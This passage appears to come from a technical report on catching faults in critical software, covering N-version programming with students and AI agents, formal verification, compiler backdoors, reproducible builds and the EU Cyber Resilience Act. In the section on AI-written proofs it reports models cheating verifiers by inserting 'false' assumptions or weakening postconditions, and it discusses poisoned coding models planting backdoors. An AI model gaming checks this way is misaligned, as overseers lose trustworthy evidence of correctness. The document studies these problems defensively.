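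A disagreement between two versions doesn't show which one is right, so comparing them is most useful where the system can fall back to a safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. The system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, and the crew could still land safely without it. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement turned the signals red. A system that has to keep running needs a vote among three or more versions, or a person who can quickly decide which answer to use.

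The A310 needed a tolerance because two correct programs can round numbers differently. But too wide a tolerance can hide real errors. At the waterworks the faulty flow is 20% too high, so an alarm that ignores differences of up to 25% would never reveal that a program used the wrong gallon.

The case for voting rests on a simple calculation. If each of three programs fails on a share *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on a share

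3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For programs that fail once in 1,000 inputs, this is about three in a million. The result is wrong if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

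Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was wrong on less than 1% of inputs.

To check for independence, the researchers counted *K*, the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed. If program *i* fails on a share *p*ᵢ of inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

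*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)].

Everything else is a joint failure, with probability *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Over *T* inputs, the expected number is *μ* = *TP*, with a standard deviation of *σ* = √(*TP*(1 − *P*)). The test statistic expresses how far the observed number lies from the expected one:

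*z* = (*K* − *μ*) / *σ*.

*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software blog The Shape of Code, gives the expected number of joint failures, *μ*, as 127, which makes *σ* about 11. The actual number was 1,255, so *z* was about 100. If the programs had failed independently, *z* would exceed 2.33 only about 1% of the time. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

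About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with the program's limited precision. Programs from both universities failed together, so a shared teacher can't explain the result. The student with the most professional experience with such systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

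Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, and that more versions might make up for this.

### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains that when some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate.

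Suppose 1% of inputs are hard. Each newly written program has a 10% chance of failing on any given hard input and never fails on the rest, so on average it fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.001 × 0.001 of inputs, or one in a million. But all the failures are among the hard inputs, so the two fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

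If the difficulty of an input is the chance that a new program fails on it, then

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance is above zero and two programs fail together more often than the independence calculation predicts. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that this variance is hard to estimate for a real program, so the model is better at explaining why programs fail together than at predicting how often they will.

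*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the model to programs developed by different methods. It replaces the variance of difficulty with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

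### The same experiment with AI agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models in five agent systems, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Each agent received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers.

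Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Twelve of the others did not produce the required program, five crashed, and four gave wrong answers. The 48 passing programs then ran on the same million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
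| Expected joint failures if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Actual joint failures | 1,255 | 429 |
| *z* | 100.5 | 29.2 |

More of the AI programs were flawless, but this doesn't show that AI agents are more reliable than professional programmers. The Shape of Code notes that programs written by people in later experiments also failed much less often than those the students wrote in 1986.

Most of the joint failures came from a single geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), for example, form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, the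 points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

The published totals imply that this mistake made 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Those 18 include programs in all three languages. None of the Codex-written programs that passed the 200 tests failed on any input.

### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 times for the worst program.

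Much of the drop in the average comes from that one program, which accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Removing such an outlier is still useful, since an operator can't know in advance which program it will be.

The groups still failed far more often than they would have if the programs had failed independently. The 115 joint failures expected under independence average about 0.1 for each of the 1,128 pairs of programs. A group of three contains three pairs, so it would have averaged about 0.3 failures instead of 131.

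A vote among three programs is wrong on the 419 inputs whenever at least two of them contain the circle mistake, which happens in 5,406 groups (31%). An alarm triggered by any disagreement can miss the mistake on those inputs only if all three programs contain it, which happens in 816 groups (5%). Some of those 816 groups would still raise an alarm, because two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong outputs.

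Testers could have found this fault with little effort by comparing the programs before use. A program with the circle mistake has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. But if testers compare it with a program that doesn't have the mistake, about 7,000 random inputs give a 95% chance that the outputs differ at least once. The testers don't need a reference program, but they do need an engineer who can work out which program handles the circle correctly.

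The anti-missile program is a single, old task. Nogueira and colleagues also simulated votes among groups of programs in their July 2026 study, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. A group passed a test if most of its programs gave the right answer, and it counted as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

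To judge these gains, the team divided them by the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

| Programs in the group | Share of possible gain, groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| In one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| From one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The team's baseline treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so part of the shortfall is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. Five programs achieved a barely larger share of the possible gain than three did.

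Combinations of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose failures overlapped least, did better than average, realising 0.59 of the possible gain in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone, compared with 0.97 for the best pair. An operator may therefore gain more from finding the best model for its task than from mixing several, provided its tests are good enough to identify that model. None of these models was among the strongest available in 2026.

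### Language, vendor and specification

The circle mistake suggests why changing the programming language helps so little. The fault is in the choice of formula, and a program can use the wrong formula in Pascal, Python or Rust. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

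Using different agent systems modestly reduced identical failures. Two failing programs failed identically in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. This may explain part of the overlap between systems, and also why models give similar answers on general benchmarks. But the students in 1986 also made common mistakes, so these can occur without shared training data.

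Some problems lead different models to the same wrong approach. For one of Nogueira's contest problems, many programs counted step by step instead of using a single formula, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four of the models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. Using a different vendor's model therefore helps if that model avoids the shared approach, but the vendor's name gives little indication of whether it will.

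The specification is the one thing that all versions share by design. If it gives the meter's unit only as "gallons", three programmers in three countries may all choose the wrong gallon. Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the shared faults trace to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis doesn't support this well. They identify an ambiguity only in two conditions about angles. They describe the circle mistake as a wrong shortcut, and it affected 419 of the 429 inputs with joint failures, which leaves at most 10 for the ambiguity.

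Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, and they thought it caused none of the common faults. Nogueira's contest problems were also precisely worded. Programs can therefore fail together even when the specification is clear. These results do not show how much worse the problem gets with the vague specifications that many real projects have. According to The Shape of Code, there is no known published study that measured this.

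One way to reduce the risk is to have two people write separate specifications and compare them before anyone writes a program. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that did this with formal, mathematical specifications and found faults in them. At the waterworks, one engineer might write "US gallons" where the other writes "gallons", and the comparison would reveal the ambiguity before it could affect any code.

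Operators can also require different methods, which Littlewood and Miller recommend on theoretical grounds. A general request for originality is probably not enough. One of Nogueira's prompts asked for unconventional solutions, and mixing prompt styles made almost no difference. A more specific instruction might work better. For example, the waterworks could have one program calculate the flow from the meter and another from how fast the water level in the tank falls. The gallon mistake could then affect only one program.

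Even with different methods, an operator shouldn't multiply the programs' failure rates to claim an extremely low rate for the group. Multiplying assumes that the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at such low rates. Testers would have to observe the programs failing together, which takes as long as testing the whole group.

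### Planted faults

Running several versions side by side can catch planted faults that ordinary tests miss. Suppose an electricity supplier runs three billing programs, and a dishonest programmer has added a line to one of them that halves a particular customer's bill. Random tests will almost never trigger that line, but the customer's next real bill will. The other two programs will agree on the full price, so the system will use their result and raise an alarm about the difference.

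Comparing versions works against an attacker only if the attacker controls a minority of them and can't tamper with the voter. If one poisoned model wrote all three programs, they may all contain the same planted fault. Using different vendors may therefore help more against planted faults than against accidental ones, since an attacker who has tampered with one company's model may not have reached the others. Poisoned public documents are an exception, because several companies may train on them. Neither of the 2026 experiments included planted faults, so this argument is untested.

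### Old programs as test oracles

One of the two versions can be an existing program. Many organisations want to replace old software, often written in a language that few people still know, and AI agents have made translating it much cheaper. The old program can then serve as the test oracle, and any difference in the new program's behaviour counts as a possible fault. Engineers can feed both programs the same recorded inputs, such as last year's meter readings, or run tests written for the old program on the new one.

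Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a large and well-documented example. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust. About 64 copies of the model ran at once, and the translation took 11 days in May. AI reviewers compared the new code with the old, and the team ran Bun's existing tests, which included more than a million checks on each operating system. The blogger Willison (2026) notes that the team could use these tests on the new program because they were written in TypeScript, not in Zig.

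Translating Bun from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, even though all the tests passed before the team adopted the new code. The team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but did something different. In one case, a line inside a check ran in every version of the Zig program, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so only that version failed. Another fault lowered the number of file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

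Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. The count of 19 includes only faults that somebody noticed. The team might have found some of the differences sooner by also running both programs side by side on large real projects, a step the post does not describe.

Even a perfect comparison with the old program can't reveal a fault that both programs share, because it produces no difference. Bun's translation from Zig to Rust copied at least one old fault, a list index that was off by one. The old version for Mac and Linux would have written past the end of the list without warning. Rust checks such limits, so the new version crashed and revealed the fault. The new version also fixes 128 faults from the last Zig version, many of them memory leaks and crashes. But a programming language can't detect a wrong constant or a misunderstood rule, and a faithful translation will keep both.

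Comparison with the old program can also make an improvement look like a fault. One of Bun's tests passed only if a settings file with 25,000 nested levels caused an error. The new version read the file, so the test failed, but the team could see that the new behaviour was better. At the waterworks, an agent translating the old controller might happen to use the correct US gallon and get 120 litres per second where the old program gives 144. If told to remove all differences, the agent would restore the incorrect imperial gallon.

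An engineer, not the agent alone, should therefore decide what to do about each difference in a critical calculation. This review won't catch faults that the agent copies from the old program. To find those, the waterworks could have a second agent write the calculation from the specification without seeing the old code. Its results will probably differ from the old program's more often, and one of the differences may involve the gallon.

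## Checking the chain from specification to running program

Reviews, tests and comparisons examine a program's text or its behaviour on chosen inputs. They don't establish that the program is right for every input, or that the file on the waterworks' controller came from the text its engineers reviewed. A fault can enter at each step in getting a program onto the controller. Someone writes a specification, and a programmer or an AI model turns it into source code. A compiler then translates the source code into an executable file of machine instructions, which an installer copies to the controller.

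Some checks provide evidence that code is right, and others only that nobody has altered it.

| Link | Check | Does it catch an imperial gallon in the source? | Does it catch an attacker's change at this link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification to source | mathematical proof | only if the specification gives the size of the gallon | only if the change breaks a specified property |
| Source to executable | independent rebuild | no | yes |
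| Executable to installed program | digital signature | no | yes, unless the attacker has the signing key |

A controller that uses the wrong gallon can pass the last two checks every day for 20 years.

### Proving a small function

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input. Here is the waterworks' conversion routine in the style of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

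```
method ToLitresPerSecond(gallons: real) returns (litres: real)
    requires gallons >= 0.0
    ensures  litres >= 0.0
    ensures  litres * 60.0 == gallons * 3.785
{
    litres := gallons * 3.785 / 60.0;
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which must be true before the function runs. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which must be true when it finishes. The verifier replaces "litres" in each postcondition with the expression that the function calculates. The last line then becomes

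(gallons × 3.785 / 60) × 60 = gallons × 3.785,

which is true for every number. The other postcondition becomes gallons × 3.785 / 60 ≥ 0, which is true because the precondition excludes negative readings. If the function had used the imperial 4.546, the verifier would have had to prove that gallons × 4.546 = gallons × 3.785. That is true only for a reading of zero, so the verifier would reject the function.

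This proof covers every reading, rather than the single reading a test would check. The precondition also requires proof that any code calling the function never passes it a negative number. Most of the reviewers in Braz's first experiment overlooked a missing check of this kind.

An attacker can't get malicious code past a proof by making its trigger rare. Random testing would need about 3 trillion tests to find the line that halves one customer's electricity bill. But if a postcondition defines the correct bill for every account, a program with that line can't be validly proved to meet it. An operator who trusts the specification and the verifier therefore doesn't have to trust the programmer or the model that wrote the code.

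### Why the author has to supply the proof

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that can judge every program without help. Suppose a tool could tell whether any given program converts gallons correctly. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P*, ignores the result and then does the correct conversion. The new program converts gallons correctly exactly when *P* eventually stops. The tool could therefore tell whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

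The difficulty disappears if the author has to supply a proof along with the code. A checker then only has to confirm that each of a finite number of steps follows a fixed rule, which is much easier than finding the steps. If the proof has a gap, the checker rejects the program, even if the program is correct.

The part of the Lean language that checks proofs is small enough for experts to examine closely. Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, which saves the author work. But the solver is a large program, and a fault in it could cause Dafny to accept a false proof.

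### What proof has cost people

Writing a proof by hand has usually taken far more work than writing the program. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and devices. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly two person-years to write. The proof, completed in 2009, was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, of which about 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable tools and methods. Even counting only those 11 person-years, an expert would prove only about 800 lines of code a year.

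Testing found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work then found another 144. But the 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of low-level code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the executable file on some processors.

CompCert, a C compiler from France, comes with a proof that the executable behaves as the source code specifies. The work took roughly six person-years. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 faults to the developers. All the compilers sometimes produced wrong code without warning, but in CompCert the researchers found such faults only in parts that the proof didn't cover, despite about six years of processor time spent looking for others. This is unusually good evidence for the value of proof, because the researchers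 had no stake in CompCert and tested the other compilers in the same way.

### AI models that write proofs

Formal verification could cost much less if AI models can write the proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the verifier's error messages after each one. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines.

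| Language | Who finds the proof | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | mostly an automatic solver | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | mostly an automatic solver | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | mostly the author | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must account for the limited size of numbers in a real computer. On the easier task of adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in this study.

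Some models tried to cheat, often by inserting the assumption "false", from which any statement follows. Others tried to replace the postcondition with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues blocked these tricks automatically, and an operator who accepts AI-written proofs would have to do the same.

Scores have risen in 2026, but the tests have also changed. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes an agent that raised the success rate on a set of small Lean tasks from 15% to 55% with a low computing budget. That rate also counts as successes the tasks the agent proved impossible.

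*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moved from single functions to whole projects. Its benchmark contains 43 projects with 2,705 specifications, and agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met the specifications. GPT-5.5 completed 27 projects at its highest reasoning setting and 2 at its default setting, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for the proof.

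The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications but left 16 projects incomplete. Only six of those had five or fewer specifications left to prove, and nine had more than ten. Even a project with one unproven specification may contain the fault that the proof would have ruled out. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove, 14% failed because the graders rejected its answer as cheating. Ye and colleagues didn't test the models released since the summer.

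These results don't form a trend, because projects are harder than single functions, the newer agents had more time and better tools, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that no Lean or Verus benchmark has become the standard. Still, agents can now complete some projects that would have taken a specialist much longer than 90 minutes, though none of these projects is close to seL4 in difficulty or importance.

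The models in the vericoding and Vero tests also received finished specifications, which a waterworks would first have to write. An AI system called VCG writes its own specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), by VCG's developers Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, reports that it succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on a set of Rust tasks that it had to complete from start to finish. The best previously published result was 5.5%, from GPT-5.5, though under different conditions.

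### Proofs that leave out the property that matters

If the waterworks' specification contained only the line "ensures litres >= 0.0", the verifier would accept the function with either gallon, as well as a function that always returns zero. Each proof would be valid, because a proof covers only what the specification states.

A specification can also contain the mistake. If the postcondition uses 4.546, the verifier will accept the faulty function and reject a correct one. If the precondition is impossible to meet, for example because it requires a reading to be both above 100 and below 50, the verifier will accept any postcondition, since no input can violate it.

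Vempaty and colleagues measured how often a verifier accepts AI-written programs without checking that their results are correct. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 Dafny programs for a set of short exercises, following an earlier team's published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition (a condition the result must satisfy). For those, Dafny had checked mainly that the code stops and doesn't do anything undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. The programs included examples of correct answers, but Dafny assumes such examples hold during the proof and checks them only when the program runs.

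Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. The paper emphasizes this figure but acknowledges that a postcondition can be useful without such a reference. The 94.7% figure is stronger evidence. A supplier could truthfully advertise these programs as "99% verified" without proving that any of them gives the right answer.

More carefully written specifications also have gaps. VCG proves programs against a specification, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. Most of those specifications probably omitted something, though wrong tests or faulty tools could explain some of the failures.

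A specification can easily omit speed. In five of the Vero results that Ye and colleagues examined by hand, an agent had swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, less efficient one. The new code gave correct results and met every specification. The delay would be acceptable in a program that schedules the pumps overnight, but a controller that calculates the right setting too late has failed. Verification would probably have missed the lock in Microsoft's gateway for the same reason, because ordinary postconditions describe a function's result, not its behavior under heavy load. Vero also contains little code that runs many tasks at once, because such code was hard to translate into Lean.

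Engineers can test a specification before they rely on it. One way is to turn the postcondition into a runnable check and give it answers known to be wrong. An engineer at the waterworks could enter 1,902 gallons per minute with a result of 144 litres per second. The full postcondition rejects this pair, while "litres >= 0.0" accepts it and is therefore too weak. This method resembles mutation testing and has the same limit, since somebody must know that 144 is wrong.

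Proof attempts can also expose faulty specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that the supplied code violated it. This uncovered several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. In Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, people checked a sample of the successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from their original language.

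No method based on the program alone can show that the meter sends US gallons, so someone has to look it up or measure it.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Even if the source code is correct, the compiler may add something to the program. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack of this kind that leaves no trace in any source code. Wheeler (2010) explains the attack in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* and credits the idea to two earlier researchers, Karger and Schell.

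The attack works because developers usually compile a compiler with an earlier version of itself. Thompson changed a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He then added a routine that recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both changes into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete the changes from the source.

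From then on, anyone who read the compiler's source would find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the infected compiler would produce another infected compiler. Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. He had also altered the tool that displays machine instructions so that it hid the added code.

Wheeler's method for detecting the attack, *diverse double-compiling*, needs a second compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's executable, *s* its published source and *T* the second compiler. Let c(*s*, *X*) be the file that compiler *X* produces from *s*.

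1. As a control, the tester compiles *s* with *A*. The result, c(*s*, *A*), should be identical to *A*. An infected compiler passes this step as well, so it only shows that the process is repeatable.
2. The tester compiles *s* with *T*, which gives a new compiler *B* = c(*s*, *T*). Its bytes will normally differ from those of *A*, because *T* chooses different machine instructions. But if *s* really is the source of *A*, the two compilers behave the same way.
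3. The tester compiles *s* again, this time with *B*. Since *B* behaves like *A*, it should turn *s* into exactly the same file.

The test is whether

c(*s*, c(*s*, *T*)) = *A*,

bit for bit. If so, *A* contains nothing that is missing from its source. The suspect compiler can't interfere with this result, because it never runs in steps 2 and 3.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The tester must have genuine copies of *A* and *s* and a trustworthy way to compare the files. The compiler must always produce the same output from the same source and settings. *T* must interpret the source as *A* does. *T* can be slow and have faults, even a backdoor of its own, as long as none of them affects this compilation in the same way as a backdoor in *A*. These requirements on *T* are much weaker than those of N-version programming.

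If the files differ, the cause may not be malicious. In the first demonstration, on a small C compiler called tcc, Wheeler had to resolve problems with how the compiler handled certain numbers. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) extends the method to compilers built with a different parent compiler. It reports tests on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately infected one.

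A match proves only that the executable is unaltered, so any backdoor or mistake in the source will be in the executable too. An attacker can exploit this by putting the self-copying code into the source of a single version and removing it from the next. A reviewer who reads only the latest source will miss the code, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release.

A poisoned coding model resembles Thompson's compiler because it turns an innocent request into a program with a backdoor. Double-compiling doesn't work here, because a request in English doesn't determine a program's exact bytes and two honest models will produce different programs. Unlike Thompson's compiler, though, a coding model usually produces source code, which people can read and test.

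### Rebuilding software to compare it

For ordinary programs, a simpler comparison is enough if their builds are *reproducible*, meaning that the same source, tools and settings always produce an identical file. Many builds aren't reproducible, for example because they write the current time into the file. Once a developer has removed such differences, anyone with the source can rebuild the program and compare the result with the official download. If an attacker tampers with one build server, the file it produces won't match anyone else's.

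Since 9 May 2026, Debian, one of the most widely used Linux systems, has blocked packages that fail a reproducibility check from entering "testing", the stage before a stable release, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. The rule applies to new packages and to existing ones whose reproducibility gets worse, as heise online's *Debian 14* explains. It apparently doesn't remove older packages that have never been reproducible.

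Whether a rebuild reveals tampering also depends on which source people start from. Rebuilding XZ Utils from its release package would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, because that package contained the script that activated it.

Reproducible builds also can't rule out that everyone uses the same infected compiler. *Bootstrappable* builds deal with this by starting from a program so small that a person can check it byte by byte. That program builds a slightly larger one, and so on until the chain reaches a modern compiler. Since 2023, the Linux system Guix has been able to build its software this way from a 357-byte program, although the process still runs on an existing operating system and hardware. Few other systems have gone this far.

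This is harder for infrastructure operators, because makers of industrial controllers seldom publish their source code. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation could receive the source in confidence, carry out the checks and publish a fingerprint of each approved file. A utility could then check its copy against the fingerprint without seeing the source.

### Signatures, provenance and bills of materials

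A supplier signs a program by calculating a short fingerprint of the file and encoding it with a secret key. The customer's computer uses the matching public key to confirm that the file came from the holder of the secret key and hasn't changed since it was signed. Any file the supplier signed will pass this check, including a faulty one. CrowdStrike's faulty file of July 2024 came from CrowdStrike itself, so a valid signature would not have protected customers.

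Provenance goes back one step further, to the build. The framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) divides it into four levels, which SLSA's *Build* defines:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | a record of the build | against mistakes, but the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | a hosted build service that creates and signs the record | against tampering after the build |
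| 3 | a hardened service that separates builds and keeps the signing key away from them | against tampering during the build |

With a level 3 record, the waterworks can be confident that its controller software came from the official source through the official process. If that source uses the wrong gallon, the record will correctly trace the program back to it without revealing the error.

These records don't identify AI-written code. They must include who built the package, by what process and from what source, but the builder is typically an automated service, not the code's author. Version 1.2 of the framework also covers the history of the source code. But according to SLSA's description of this part, only a project's owner decides how people may change the code, so some owners could require a label on every change a model wrote and others could leave it out. Even where the label was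 mandatory, changes by an agent working under a developer's name would go unlabeled unless the developer disclosed using one.

A *software bill of materials* lists the components in a program, such as outside libraries, and shows how they depend on each other. It is most useful after someone discovers a flaw. When the flaw in Log4j became public, many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained it. With a complete list, they could have found out in minutes.

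Such a list doesn't show who wrote a component either. Some formats can include AI models that are part of a product, but a model that only helped write the product isn't part of it. If a hundred waterworks asked the same model for a conversion routine and got the same faulty one, each copy would count as that waterworks' own code. None of their bills of materials would list the routine, so searching them wouldn't find it.

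### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes some of these practices compulsory for hardware and software sold in the EU. It takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | all other requirements |

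From December 2027, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must test security regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay and distribute updates securely. Products must also protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes and report any corruption. Manufacturers must also draw up a bill of materials covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". Log4j often entered a product as a component of another component, so a list that met only this minimum could have left it out.

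Operators may not see the list. According to *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, manufacturers don't have to publish it but must give it to the authorities on a reasoned request. A waterworks that wants the list should ask for it in the purchase contract.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duty is already in force. Manufacturers have 24 hours to make the first report, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), although small firms don't face a fine for missing that deadline. The duty also covers products already on the market and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. But Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, and that manufacturers don't have to search old products for flaws. A fault that no one has found therefore goes unreported.

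Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the other requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. Because industrial controllers can stay in use for decades, many plants will run exempt equipment well into the 2040s.

The act's essential requirements concern security, but not all hidden faults are security problems. A controller that uses the wrong gallon could meet all of the requirements if an attacker can't exploit the mistake. They also don't include proofs, reproducible builds or a record of which code an AI model wrote.

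The act doesn't cover software that a public body develops only for its own use, because according to the preamble such software doesn't count as being on the market. A town that has an AI agent write a controller for its waterworks would not have to meet these requirements, but a company that sold the town the same controller would.

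## Monitoring systems in operation

Most of the checks described so far happen before a program goes live. Some faults will get past them, so operators also need ways to notice when a running system goes wrong and to limit the harm it can do in the meantime.

### Staged rollout and shadow operation

In a *staged rollout*, the operator installs a new system at a few sites first and continues only if nothing goes wrong there. Suppose a hundred waterworks will get a new controller program with a fault that causes a failure at each site on one day in 1,000. A trial at five sites for 30 days covers 150 site-days, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^150, or 14%. Once all hundred sites have the program, there will be a failure about every ten days. The trial would need about 3,000 site-days, such as 50 sites for two months, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

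Adding sites doesn't help if the trigger never occurs during the trial. The billing program that mishandles the repeated hour in autumn would pass a trial from January to September, even with a million customers. Microsoft rolled out its gateway change over several weeks in 2026, but the load that triggered the fault came months later.

In *shadow operation*, the new system receives live data and calculates what it would do, while the old system stays in control. The new system's mistakes do no harm, and the old system serves as the test oracle. Suppose the new controller uses the imperial gallon and the old one does not. The first time the flow reaches 120 litres per second, engineers will see the new controller calculate 288 milligrams of chlorine per second instead of 240. In a winter trial where the flow stays below 100 litres per second, the two controllers' outputs will match.

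A shadow system is also never tested on the results of its own decisions. A controller that overreacts might add far too much chlorine when the level is low and then far too little, which in live use would make the level swing up and down. In shadow operation the old controller keeps the level steady, so the new one has little to overreact to. An AI agent can run in shadow by proposing commands that engineers compare with their own, but this doesn't show what the agent would do after one of its commands went wrong.

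Neither method offers much protection against a planted fault. Whoever plants it can set it to activate on a date after the trial, or only once the program detects that the pump is obeying its commands.

### Checking sensor readings against physics

The water level in a tank depends on how much flows in and out, whatever the software reports. *Physics-based detection* uses such relationships. A model predicts the next sensor reading, and a detector examines the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and actual readings.

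A *stateless* test raises an alarm if a single residual is too large. A *stateful* test also adds up small differences over time. A common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + |r(t)| − d).

Here *r*(*t*) is the residual at time *t*, and *d* is an allowance for normal noise. Engineers set *d* a little above the usual size of the residual, so *S* stays near zero during normal operation. The alarm sounds when *S* passes a threshold, and *S* then resets to zero.

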